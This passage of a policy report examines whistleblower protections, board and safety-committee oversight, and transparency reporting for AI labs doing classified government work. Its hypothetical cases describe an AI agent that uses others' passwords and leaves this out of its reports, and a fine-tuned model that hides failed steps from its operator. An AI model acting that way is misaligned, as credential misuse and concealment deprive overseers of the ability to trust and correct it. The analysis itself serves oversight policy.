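- White House lawyers wanted to consider whether to claim executive privilege, the president's power to withhold some communications from Congress.

The shutdown accounts for about a sixth of the 257 days between the complaint and Fox's letter of 2 February. According to Fox, Gabbard said in December that nobody had told her permission for the transfer was pending. She approved it on 30 January. A few leaders and their staff then read the complaint and handed it back. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said he still had no instructions for sharing it with the rest of the intelligence committees. He told CBS News that the process "does not take eight months".

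The complaint may have been weak, but a strong one would have waited just as long, because the delay came before anyone in Congress could judge its merits. Gabbard also had to approve how a complaint against her would reach Congress, which is a bad arrangement even if she did nothing to slow it down. The 1998 act set deadlines for the inspector general's decision and for forwarding a credible complaint, but none for giving the employee security instructions.

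A complaint about a model in a compartmented project could face the same obstacles. The inspector general would also need cleared staff who understand how such models fail, and there are presumably few of them.

### California's protection for AI workers

SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, added whistleblower protections to the state's labour code, but only for "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This presumably covers a red-teamer but may not cover an engineer who maintains servers on a Secret network and happens to see an alarming log. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of the law. The new provisions also refer to employees and not to independent contractors.

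A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the transparency act. The first test is demanding because the act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk applies here too, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The second will often be easier to meet, because a large developer breaks the act if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework.

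Large developers must also let covered employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee a monthly update on any investigation and share the reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

The rules on proof favour employees. Once an employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for an early order to stop the retaliation, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

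These rules matter because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A law that puts the heavier burden of proof on the employer at least makes it produce its evidence.

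The public will see little of what employees report. Their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports, leaving out anything that would compromise national security.

### The federal bill

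A broader bill before Congress, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report any breach of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let somebody steal an advanced AI system, and any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no casualty threshold and no exclusion for lawful federal activity.

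The reference to danger is a response to a complaint from inside the labs. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn about advanced AI. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws hadn't helped the employees because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Successful complainants would get their jobs back and twice the pay they had lost. Employers couldn't use an arbitration clause or any other contract to take these rights away.

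The bill protects "any lawful act" of giving information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a responsible person at the company. It never mentions classified information. It doesn't name officials with clearances who could receive a classified report, provide a secure way to send one, or address what happens if the government revokes the employee's clearance. Whether the bill protects someone who discloses classified evidence therefore depends on whether other laws make the disclosure lawful.

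The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Like the FRONTIER Act, it lapses in early January unless Congress passes it before then. Democrats will then hold both chambers, as Lau and colleagues report, so Grassley will presumably lose his chair. Support from both parties should help the bill's chances in the new Congress, and a new version would be a good opportunity to add a procedure for classified reports.

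### The laws compared

| Law | Whom it covers | Who may receive the report | Remedy for retaliation | Help with a revoked clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence whistleblower act (1998) | Employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | None of its own in the 1998 text | None |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 | Federal employees in intelligence agencies; for clearances, in other agencies too | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence | Agency review, then a panel that can only recommend | The panel can recommend that the agency reconsider |
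| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors | Agency heads, inspectors general, the Director, the intelligence committees and their members | The same review; generally no lawsuit over a dismissal | Only through section 3341(j) |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Employees of Pentagon contractors, except on intelligence work | Inspectors general, the GAO, members of Congress, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, responsible managers | Reinstatement and compensation, with a jury trial if the department doesn't act | Only through section 3341(j) |
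| SB 53 | Developers' employees responsible for critical-incident risk | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a responsible colleague | A lawsuit, early court orders and legal fees | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, responsible people at the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | None |

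### One engineer's choices

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance works for a lab in San Francisco. She supports the lab's AI agent on an Army logistics network, and her job includes assessing how it could cause serious incidents. In the logs, she finds that the agent has used other people's passwords eleven times and left this out of its reports every time. She asks her manager to test the commercial version for the same behavior. The lab promised in its safety framework to run such a test after a failure of this kind, but the manager refuses because a release is due. The logs are classified, but the manager's refusal probably isn't, since it happened in an ordinary meeting.

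She can start with a more senior person at the lab who has a clearance and needs to know about the logs. If Section 4701 covers the lab's agreement, it protects reports to managers responsible for dealing with misconduct. SB 53 protects reports to anyone with authority over her. She has to talk in an approved room or on an approved system, but otherwise this is the easy case.

The lab's head of safety may have no clearance. SB 53 would still protect the employee for telling him, because he has authority to investigate and the act does not require the listener to be cleared. But showing him the log could be a crime under the Espionage Act, and SB 53 would not protect her from federal prosecution. Even its protection against her employer might fail, since the act gives way to federal law and to contracts with federal agencies that strictly conflict with it.

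The company's anonymous internal channel has the same problem, though less obviously. It probably runs on ordinary company computers, so typing in details from the logs would put classified information on an unclassified system. The lab would then have to share her report with its officers and directors, some of whom it may have formally excluded from access to classified information. She could safely report through the channel that the lab had refused a test its framework requires, as long as she didn't explain how she knew the test was needed.

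The Pentagon's inspector general is probably her best choice for the logs themselves. The office has investigators with security clearances and can take complaints over classified networks. It is on section 4701's list and is also a federal authority under SB 53, so both laws could protect the same report. If she had supported an intelligence agency instead, she would lose section 4701's protection and the right to a jury trial that comes with it, but she could still make the report and use section 3234.

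Reporting to Congress is more difficult. Members need no clearance, and section 4701 lists them as recipients, but the 2013 law that gave the section most of its present form states that it creates no right to disclose classified information. The 1998 act probably doesn't help her, because an Army parts list isn't an intelligence activity.

Congress and the presidency have also disagreed for decades about whether employees need permission to give classified information to members of Congress. In the 1998 act, Congress declared that the law gave no basis for requiring employees to get authorisation before telling the intelligence committees about wrongdoing. President Clinton signed it but maintained that he could still control such disclosures. If the new federal bill passed, she would still face this dispute, because a court would have to decide whether giving the log to a member of Congress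 was a "lawful act". She would be unwise to risk becoming the test case. Sending the log to a member's general office address would be worse, because the aide who opened it might have no clearance.

The two bodies of law conflict most plainly over disclosures to California's attorney general. SB 53 lists the attorney general first among those she may tell. But state lawyers normally have no clearance for a Pentagon network and no need to know about it, so giving them the log could be a federal crime. She can report the refused test if she leaves out the operation and the logs. She should ask a security official or a cleared lawyer to check her wording, because even "the agent steals passwords" might be classified.

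None of these laws would protect her for telling METR or a reporter, even if she left out every secret. An embedded evaluator has the lab's permission to ask questions, but that doesn't give employees a legal right to answer them.

She would do best to divide her complaint, giving the inspector general the logs and the attorney general an account of what the lab promised and failed to do. If she can reproduce the fault in the commercial agent with invented data, the state will have evidence it can act on. Neither office will then have all the facts unless the inspector general looks into the commercial model or the Pentagon agrees to release some of the logs.

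In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 does not protect a disclosure if the worker commits an offence by making it. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many damaging disclosures by government contractors an offence, with no public-interest defence. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, but the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

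### The OpenAI dismissals

No employee of a frontier lab seems to have said publicly that they used any of these routes for classified work. The closest recent dispute is over company secrets, and no published account suggests that classified information was involved. It began when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

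OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. A week later, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. It told the Journal that it had not fired them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out".

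The researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR "was my job". Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked OpenAI's intellectual property, which he denies doing.

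Wang's case seems to have been about email. OpenAI mentioned "accessing" sensitive information as well as handling it in its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that an executive had given Wang access to their inbox for recruiting, and that IT failed to remove it when she asked. They say she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny that any of them leaked a story about new model designs to The Information.

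OpenAI could have had a good reason to act. Model designs are valuable, and Anthropic also keeps them out of what its staff may share with METR. Disappearing messages make a leak hard to rule out, but they are also a common privacy setting, and using them doesn't show what the messages contained. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate. It could describe the rule each researcher broke without revealing any design.

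Even if the researchers' account is accurate, their contacts with METR and other outsiders would have had little protection, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. Their warnings inside the company are a better basis for a claim. Korbak says he had raised concerns for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes OpenAI fired him for this. If he was a covered employee and could show reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk, SB 53 could protect those warnings, and OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason for firing him. None of the three appears to have brought a claim.

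They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened, since METR is one of the four assessors in the pilot OpenAI announced in November. But under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo, another of the four, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. An employee's warning could therefore reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

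Another OpenAI story, in mid-October, concerned an alleged attempt at secret recording. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers think the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The published accounts of the dismissals don't connect the three researchers with the alleged attempt. Even if tighter controls are justified, they could make it harder for safety staff to gather evidence of a problem.

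On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). In 11 sets of questions, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute, but they included OpenAI's explanation in the letter.

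In the letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives internally, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar had written to OpenAI about its security before, and the company's reply of 31 August didn't mention those warnings. The new letter set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an answer.

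## Board and safety-team authority over compartmented projects

Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face breach, but they needed the executives or the board to act. A board can order a lab to delay or retest a model, which no outside evaluator can do. But many directors have no security clearance, so in classified work they may be responsible for a model they aren't allowed to ask about.

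### Who has to be cleared

A cleared company's senior manager and two security officials always need clearances. The government also looks at anyone who holds a majority of the shares or can influence the company's management or its classified contracts, which normally includes the directors. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the agency that supervises the company's security can require these people to get clearances or let the board exclude them from classified information by formal resolution.

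The resolution uses set wording in which the board must affirm that the excluded person will not need or receive any classified information and holds no position from which they could "adversely affect" how the company carries out its classified contracts. A narrower version excludes someone only from information at higher classification levels.

This wording is awkward for a safety committee, whose purpose is to affect what the company does. If its uncleared members can halt a classified deployment, the board may find it hard to affirm that they have no such influence. A lab could reply that stopping an unsafe model isn't an "adverse" effect, and that the rule is meant to protect secrets. That reading is reasonable, but the Pentagon might disagree if it was waiting for the model. The easiest way to satisfy the agency would be to remove the committee's authority over classified contracts.

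The cleared company may also be a subsidiary. The Pentagon made its 2025 agreements with OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google Public Sector, not with the parent companies. A parent must normally hold a clearance at least as high as its subsidiary's or be formally excluded from the subsidiary's classified information. If the parent is excluded, its whole board could lawfully know nothing about the subsidiary's secret work.

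The senior manager must "remain fully informed" of the classified operations and can't delegate accountability for them. Even so, a chief executive may lack access to a compartmented project. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX (which now owns xAI), had a Top Secret clearance but not the further access that some of the company's secret work required.

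Each year the senior manager must certify that the company has inspected its own security and briefed the other key managers on the results. The rules don't require a similar briefing on whether the company's product behaves safely.

### Foreign owners

A company also needs government approval of its ownership. If a foreign investor could influence classified work, the government asks for one of several arrangements, depending on how much power the investor has:

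- If the investor can't appoint a director, a board resolution shutting it out of classified matters may be enough.
- If it has a seat on the board but doesn't control the company, the two sides sign a security control agreement.
- If it does control the company, they may sign a special security agreement. The owner keeps some seats, but its representatives can't see classified information, and cleared American directors with no previous ties to the company must outnumber them.
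- Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to cleared Americans whom the government has approved. It keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling the company.

Under the last three arrangements, the company must also have a permanent Government Security Committee made up of cleared directors.

SoftBank, a Japanese group, owns more than a tenth of OpenAI's for-profit company, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. These foreign stakes probably don't amount to control. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, so a board resolution might be enough to address SoftBank's stake.

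Britain's BAE Systems owns one of the Pentagon's larger suppliers under a special security agreement that limits what the parent company can see. In 2006 BAE's chief executive, Mike Turner, said that he and his British colleagues saw the American business's financial results, but that many of its programmes and technologies were hidden from them. This arrangement has let a foreign company own sensitive American work for decades, but it would be a poor model for a safety committee, which needs to know about the technology more than the profits.

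The government has also had problems supervising these arrangements. In 2005 the GAO found that the Pentagon couldn't ensure its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient, partly because it didn't systematically collect and analyse information about them.

### Cleared committees at Boeing and Lockheed Martin

Some American-owned contractors have voluntarily set up board committees whose members hold security clearances. Boeing's board has had a Special Programs Committee, and Lockheed Martin's has had a Classified Business and Security Committee. These committees review secret programmes that the full board can't examine.

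There is little public evidence of how well these committees work, and most of it is financial. Lockheed recorded about $1.7 billion of losses on classified programmes in the last quarter of 2024, then another $950 million on one of them in the second quarter of 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee warned about the losses or was told too late to prevent them. The other directors and the shareholders learned the amounts because securities law requires companies to disclose large losses even when the programme is secret. No similar law requires a lab to tell its shareholders that a classified model has started to deceive its users.

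These committees show that a board can split into cleared and uncleared members and still function. They are weaker evidence that the cleared members will refuse the customer, since there seems to be no public case of such a committee stopping a programme because it was unsafe.

### The labs' safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal powers of any internal check at the labs. It belongs to the nonprofit's board and reviews how the company develops and deploys models. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When directors of the for-profit company decide safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Below the committee, a staff body, the Safety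 Advisory Group, advises the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. When he had to testify in Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026, he said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony but found no details of when or why the committee had acted.

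It is unclear whether the committee has a say over classified work. The campaign asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract and how it interprets the "safety and security" decisions that the committee may approve. The campaign also found no sign that the nonprofit had hired staff to help the committee's part-time members. The campaign isn't neutral, since one of its member groups helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon contracts, but OpenAI could answer both questions without revealing secrets.

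Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board, and he receives any safety information its directors get. These rights come from OpenAI's commitments to the state and don't override federal secrecy law. If the company briefed one cleared director on a compartmented project, Kolter would still need a clearance and the government's permission to join the briefing.

The committee had four members in November 2025. One of them, Paul Nakasone, is a retired general who led Cyber Command and the NSA, so he must have held very high clearances. Neither his current clearance status nor that of the other members is public. The government doesn't publish lists of cleared people, so outsiders usually have to guess from a director's past jobs. Those jobs also don't show whether a director has access to a particular project today.

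Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in the company, who elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trust can therefore change who runs Anthropic, but it doesn't approve each model. Under version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force when Anthropic announced Claude Gov, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model that might have dangerous capabilities. They had to share the decision and the report behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, has served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, and might get cleared more easily than most. But the trust as a whole could not read a classified report unless the government gave every trustee access.

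At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects, and the AGI Safety Council deals with the risks of very capable future systems. Both are made up of company employees, so their power depends on Google's management. The laboratory is based in London, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is British. The US government normally clears only American citizens, though in rare cases it grants foreigners limited access up to the Secret level. Some of the people best able to judge a Google model may therefore be unable to review its top-secret version.

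### What "in the loop" means

OpenAI's February post on the Pentagon agreement uses the phrase "in the loop" seven times without defining it. Only two of those uses refer to safety and alignment researchers; the others refer to "personnel" or "technical experts". In military writing, a person in the loop usually has to approve an action before a system takes it, but OpenAI's researchers don't seem to have that role. *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman told employees a few days after the post that the company couldn't weigh in on individual uses, such as which military operations were good or bad.

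The post's most specific claim is that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which suggests that they study failures and adjust safeguards. That work is useful, at least on the projects the Pentagon lets them join.

OpenAI has not said that the researchers can stop a deployment. The company controls its safety software and says it won't deploy without guardrails, so a researcher who was allowed to change a classifier could block some requests. Senior executives would presumably have to decide whether to withdraw the model. They might hesitate to object to an operation, knowing that when Anthropic objected to one, the government used the objection against Anthropic in court.

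OpenAI's reporting line is only partly public. In July 2026, the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026)). OpenAI said this would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about launches. It also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and safety. In August, OpenAI told ETV Bharat that its leads on cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026)). In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, is now in charge of OpenAI's limits on military AI. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether the cleared researchers report to Jain, Zier or someone else, or which of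 these managers hold clearances.

A researcher whose manager has no clearance can still make a general request. "We should retest how this model handles failed queries before the next update" is probably unclassified, though a security officer should check it. The manager would then have to weigh the request against an important customer's wishes without seeing any evidence. The researcher could instead go to the company's senior manager, who must hold a clearance, but only if the government had admitted that person to the project. A lab could avoid this problem by refusing any compartmented project until the government had admitted at least one senior safety manager who could pause it.

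Safety staff also seem to have had little part in the original deal. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, asked in March for independent lawyers to analyse the new contract language, Gold reported. An employee told Gold that many colleagues thought the company had rushed the contract.

### Voting on a secret fine-tune

Suppose a lab's safety committee has four members and needs three votes to approve a model. One member is a retired general with access to a compartmented cyber project. The lab has fine-tuned its model for this project, training it to refuse fewer questions about malicious code, much as the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed document that The Intercept obtained. In 200 test tasks, the new version hid a failed step from its operator 12 times, compared with twice for the public version.

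| What a member would want to know | The general | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Yes | Only if the government allows it |
| Who will use the model, and for what | Yes | Perhaps "a national security customer" |
| How the public model did in safety tests | Yes | Yes |
| That hidden failures rose from 2 to 12 | Yes | Perhaps only that one result got worse |
| Whether the cleared safety staff object | Yes | Probably, without their reasons |

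If the general votes yes, the other board members can approve the model only by taking his word for it. The minutes will record four votes, even though only he has judged the evidence. If he votes no, they can outvote him without learning about the failures hidden from them. They could also refuse to approve anything they can't examine, which would be consistent but would end the lab's compartmented work. If even the project's existence is secret, the lab can't put it on the board's agenda, so the managers who have access make the decision.

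The lab could try three remedies:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear two more members | Three informed people could approve or reject the model | Clearances can take many months, and the government can refuse to admit someone |
| Delegate to a cleared subcommittee | Only people who had seen the evidence would vote | A very small group would decide, and might rely on the project's own staff for its facts |
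| Require an unclassified risk summary | Every member would know something about the danger | The government has to approve the text and could make it too vague to use |

Getting security clearances for a quorum of directors is the best of these options for an ordinary Secret deployment, where several directors might need the same information for years. It is less practical for compartmented projects, because the government would have to admit each director separately to each new project. It would also give the government, as the customer, influence over who is qualified to judge its work, and former generals and officials would probably get through the process most easily.

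A subcommittee is quicker to set up. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, generally protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report, so the other members could defend their decision to delegate. The subcommittee should have at least two members, because a lone director would have nobody to consult. It would also need a cleared technical adviser from outside the project, because a director such as a retired general may understand the operation well but not know whether 12 hidden failures in 200 are alarming.

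The lab has the most control over the risk summary, because it can require one in the contract before work starts. For this model, the summary might say that the lab had weakened some safeguards, that one measure of honesty had worsened, and that the staff who ran the tests recommended a delay. None of these statements identifies a target. If the agency won't release even that much, the committee will know before it votes that it can't make an informed decision.

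A lab would probably do best to combine the last two approaches. The subcommittee would read the full evidence, vote, and certify to the other members that the summary omitted nothing that would change a reasonable person's mind. The other members would be relying on the honesty of two people, but they could at least ask them about it later. An unacknowledged project might not allow any summary, in which case the lab would have to choose between trusting the subcommittee and turning down the work.

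### Quarterly reports from staff

Directors should also hear from employees, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' anonymous reports with them every quarter. The law has an exception for directors accused by the employee, but none for directors who lack clearances.

If a report contains classified information, federal secrecy law overrides the act. The act's redaction rule doesn't apply, because it covers only documents that developers publish. The lab should then withhold only the classified sentences from uncleared directors. For example, if an employee wrote that a manager had cancelled a promised test of a model used on a secret project, every director could normally learn about the cancelled test.

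If an employee accuses the only director with access to a project, the exception for accused directors could leave no director allowed to read the classified part of the complaint. The lab would then need to ask the government to give someone else access, or the employee could go to an inspector general.

The duty also doesn't cover some of the people the labs have appointed to oversee safety, because it refers to the developer's own officers and directors. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, and Kolter isn't a director of OpenAI's for-profit company, which is presumably the developer. He should receive the reports anyway through OpenAI's commitments to Delaware. Anthropic would have to share them with its trustees by choice or under some other agreement.

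### The accord's committee

Business Standard reports that under the White House accord of September 2026, each company is to designate an independent board committee to oversee its safety controls, receive reports from its internal teams and outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that chose a weak committee would face no penalty.

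OpenAI could designate its existing committee. Whether that committee is independent depends on how independence is defined. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but the other three members also sat on the for-profit company's board in November 2025. Not For Private Gain counted six of the foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For classified work, independence from the Pentagon also matters, and a committee of recently retired officers might have less of it than a committee of OpenAI's business partners.

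The accord also gives the committee no access to classified information. An auditor could report that the controls on a lab's public models worked well, and the committee could truthfully tell the full board so, even though neither the auditor nor the committee had seen the model on the secret network. The government is unusually well placed to close this gap, because the president who signed the accord also heads the executive branch, which decides which committee members can receive security clearances.

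## Reporting in numerical bands

A director without a clearance can't read a classified incident log, but the government might let the lab tell her roughly how many incidents it contains. Technology companies already use banded reporting for secret surveillance demands, publishing a range such as 0 to 249 to hide the exact number.

### From the Snowden leaks to a settlement

The counts cover two kinds of demand. A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records, such as names and billing details, but not for the content of messages. An order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also demand content, and the government usually needs approval from a secret court for surveillance inside the United States. Companies generally may not reveal that they have received either kind.

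In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's collection of data from large internet companies. On 11 June Google asked the government for permission to publish its totals, and a week later it petitioned the secret court. Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook filed similar motions, according to a timeline by EFF, a digital rights group.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014) describes two choices the government gave companies that summer. A company could add all its requests together, including ordinary criminal ones, and publish the total in bands of 1,000. Or it could give exact figures for criminal requests and a band of 1,000 for national security letters, but then it couldn't mention FISA orders. Under the first choice, readers learned very little about secret demands, because a company with 900 police requests and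 50 secret ones would have published the same band as one with 950 police requests and no secret ones.

The five companies settled on 27 January 2014 and dropped their cases. They could report national security letters, FISA content orders and other FISA orders separately in bands of 1,000, or all of them together in bands of 250. If they chose separate figures, they had to wait six months to publish the FISA ones, and two years for the first order on a new product. Holland (2014) reported in *Gov't, Internet companies reach deal on disclosure* that companies and privacy groups praised the deal, although the companies still couldn't disclose everything they wanted to. EFF noted that neither choice let a company say it had received no letters.

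### The four options in the statute

Congress put the settlement into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 and added two more options. The rules are now in section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The table follows the wording in U.S. Congress' *114th Congress Public Law 23*. "Selectors" are identifiers, such as email addresses, that the government uses to pick out a customer.

| Option | Bands | What the company counts | Period covered | Delay before publication |
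|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, starting with 0–999 | National security letters, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders, each separately, and the selectors each kind targeted; non-content selectors also split by legal authority | 180 days | None for letters; at least 180 days for FISA; 540 days for a first FISA order on a new platform, product or service |
| 2 | 500, starting with 0–499 | The same, without the split by legal authority | 180 days | The same |
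| 3 | 250, starting with 0–249 | All demands together, and all selectors together | 180 days | None |
| 4 | 100, starting with 0–99 | All demands together, and all selectors together | One year | At least one year |

A company must use wider bands to report each kind of demand separately, and must wait a year to use the narrowest bands. Separate categories only help readers if the company receives hundreds of demands. If it received 60 letters and five content orders in six months, it would report 0–499 for each under option 2, which is less informative than the single band of 0–249 under option 3.

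There is now little reason to choose option 1. Its only advantage over option 2 is the split by legal authority, and two of the three authorities it names come from a version of the business-records law that expired in March 2020, according to the notes in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

The government and a company can also agree on another form of publication. The statute doesn't limit what they may agree to, so a company can ask for narrower bands.

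### What OpenAI's entry reveals

OpenAI uses option 3. For July to December 2025, it reported receiving 0–249 national security demands, affecting 0–249 accounts. These demands are for users' data and are unrelated to the models it runs for the Pentagon.

The entry rules out mass collection through these demands. If they had affected 10,000 accounts, OpenAI would have had to report 10,000–10,249. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI received any demands or, if it did, whether the government wanted names or whole conversations.

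The entry also hides growth. OpenAI gives exact figures for ordinary requests. It received 57 that did not ask for content in the second half of 2024, 224 in the second half of 2025, and, according to its *Trust & transparency*, 620 in the first half of 2026. If secret demands had also risen from 57 to 224, the company would have reported 0–249 both times.

Anthropic chose option 4. Its report on ordinary requests in the second half of 2025 also gives its latest national security figures, which are 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts in 2024. Anthropic's upper limit is lower than OpenAI's because its bands are narrower, so the figures don't show which company received more demands.

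### Twitter goes to court

Twitter was not part of the 2014 settlement, but the Justice Department said the settlement's terms also applied to "similarly situated companies". On 1 April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact numbers, including any zeros, as well as bands that started at one, such as 1–99 for each kind of demand and 1–24 for all of them combined.

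The FBI took five months to reply that the figures were classified. It would let Twitter write that "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users were affected, but would not let it give a number. Twitter sued that October, objecting that the government was holding it to limits five other companies had negotiated.

The case took more than eight years to reach a decision on appeal. The trial judge at first refused to rule for the government because its evidence didn't show that the restrictions were narrow enough. She changed her mind after the FBI filed more detailed classified statements. In March 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for the government in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (opinions by Bress and VanDyke, 2023).

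In its public evidence, the FBI argued that exact figures would help adversaries. Changes over time would show how closely the government was watching a platform, and the split between content and other data would show what it was collecting. Any figure above zero for a particular kind of order would show that the government had used that method on the platform. The FBI also argued that if Twitter published exact figures, other companies would follow, and a terrorist could compare them and choose the service that the government watched least.

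Twitter argued that the FBI should have judged the harm from Twitter's own report, not from what other companies might do later. It also wanted the safeguards that courts require for film censorship, under which the government has to go to court promptly to justify a ban. It argued, too, that its lead lawyer should see the classified evidence.

The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law, which required the government to show that its restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Both sides accepted that national security was such an interest, so the dispute was over tailoring. The court found that the FBI had examined Twitter's report individually and could reasonably consider what other companies would do next. The film rules didn't apply, because Twitter wanted to publish information it received from the government in confidence. Twitter's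 lawyer had passed his background check, but the FBI decided that he had no need to know, and the court accepted this.

Judge Bress, writing for the majority, relied mainly on classified evidence that he could not describe. Judge VanDyke thought the public evidence alone was enough. EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called the ruling a "disappointing, dangerous opinion" and was especially worried about speech by companies drawn into investigations against their will. In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

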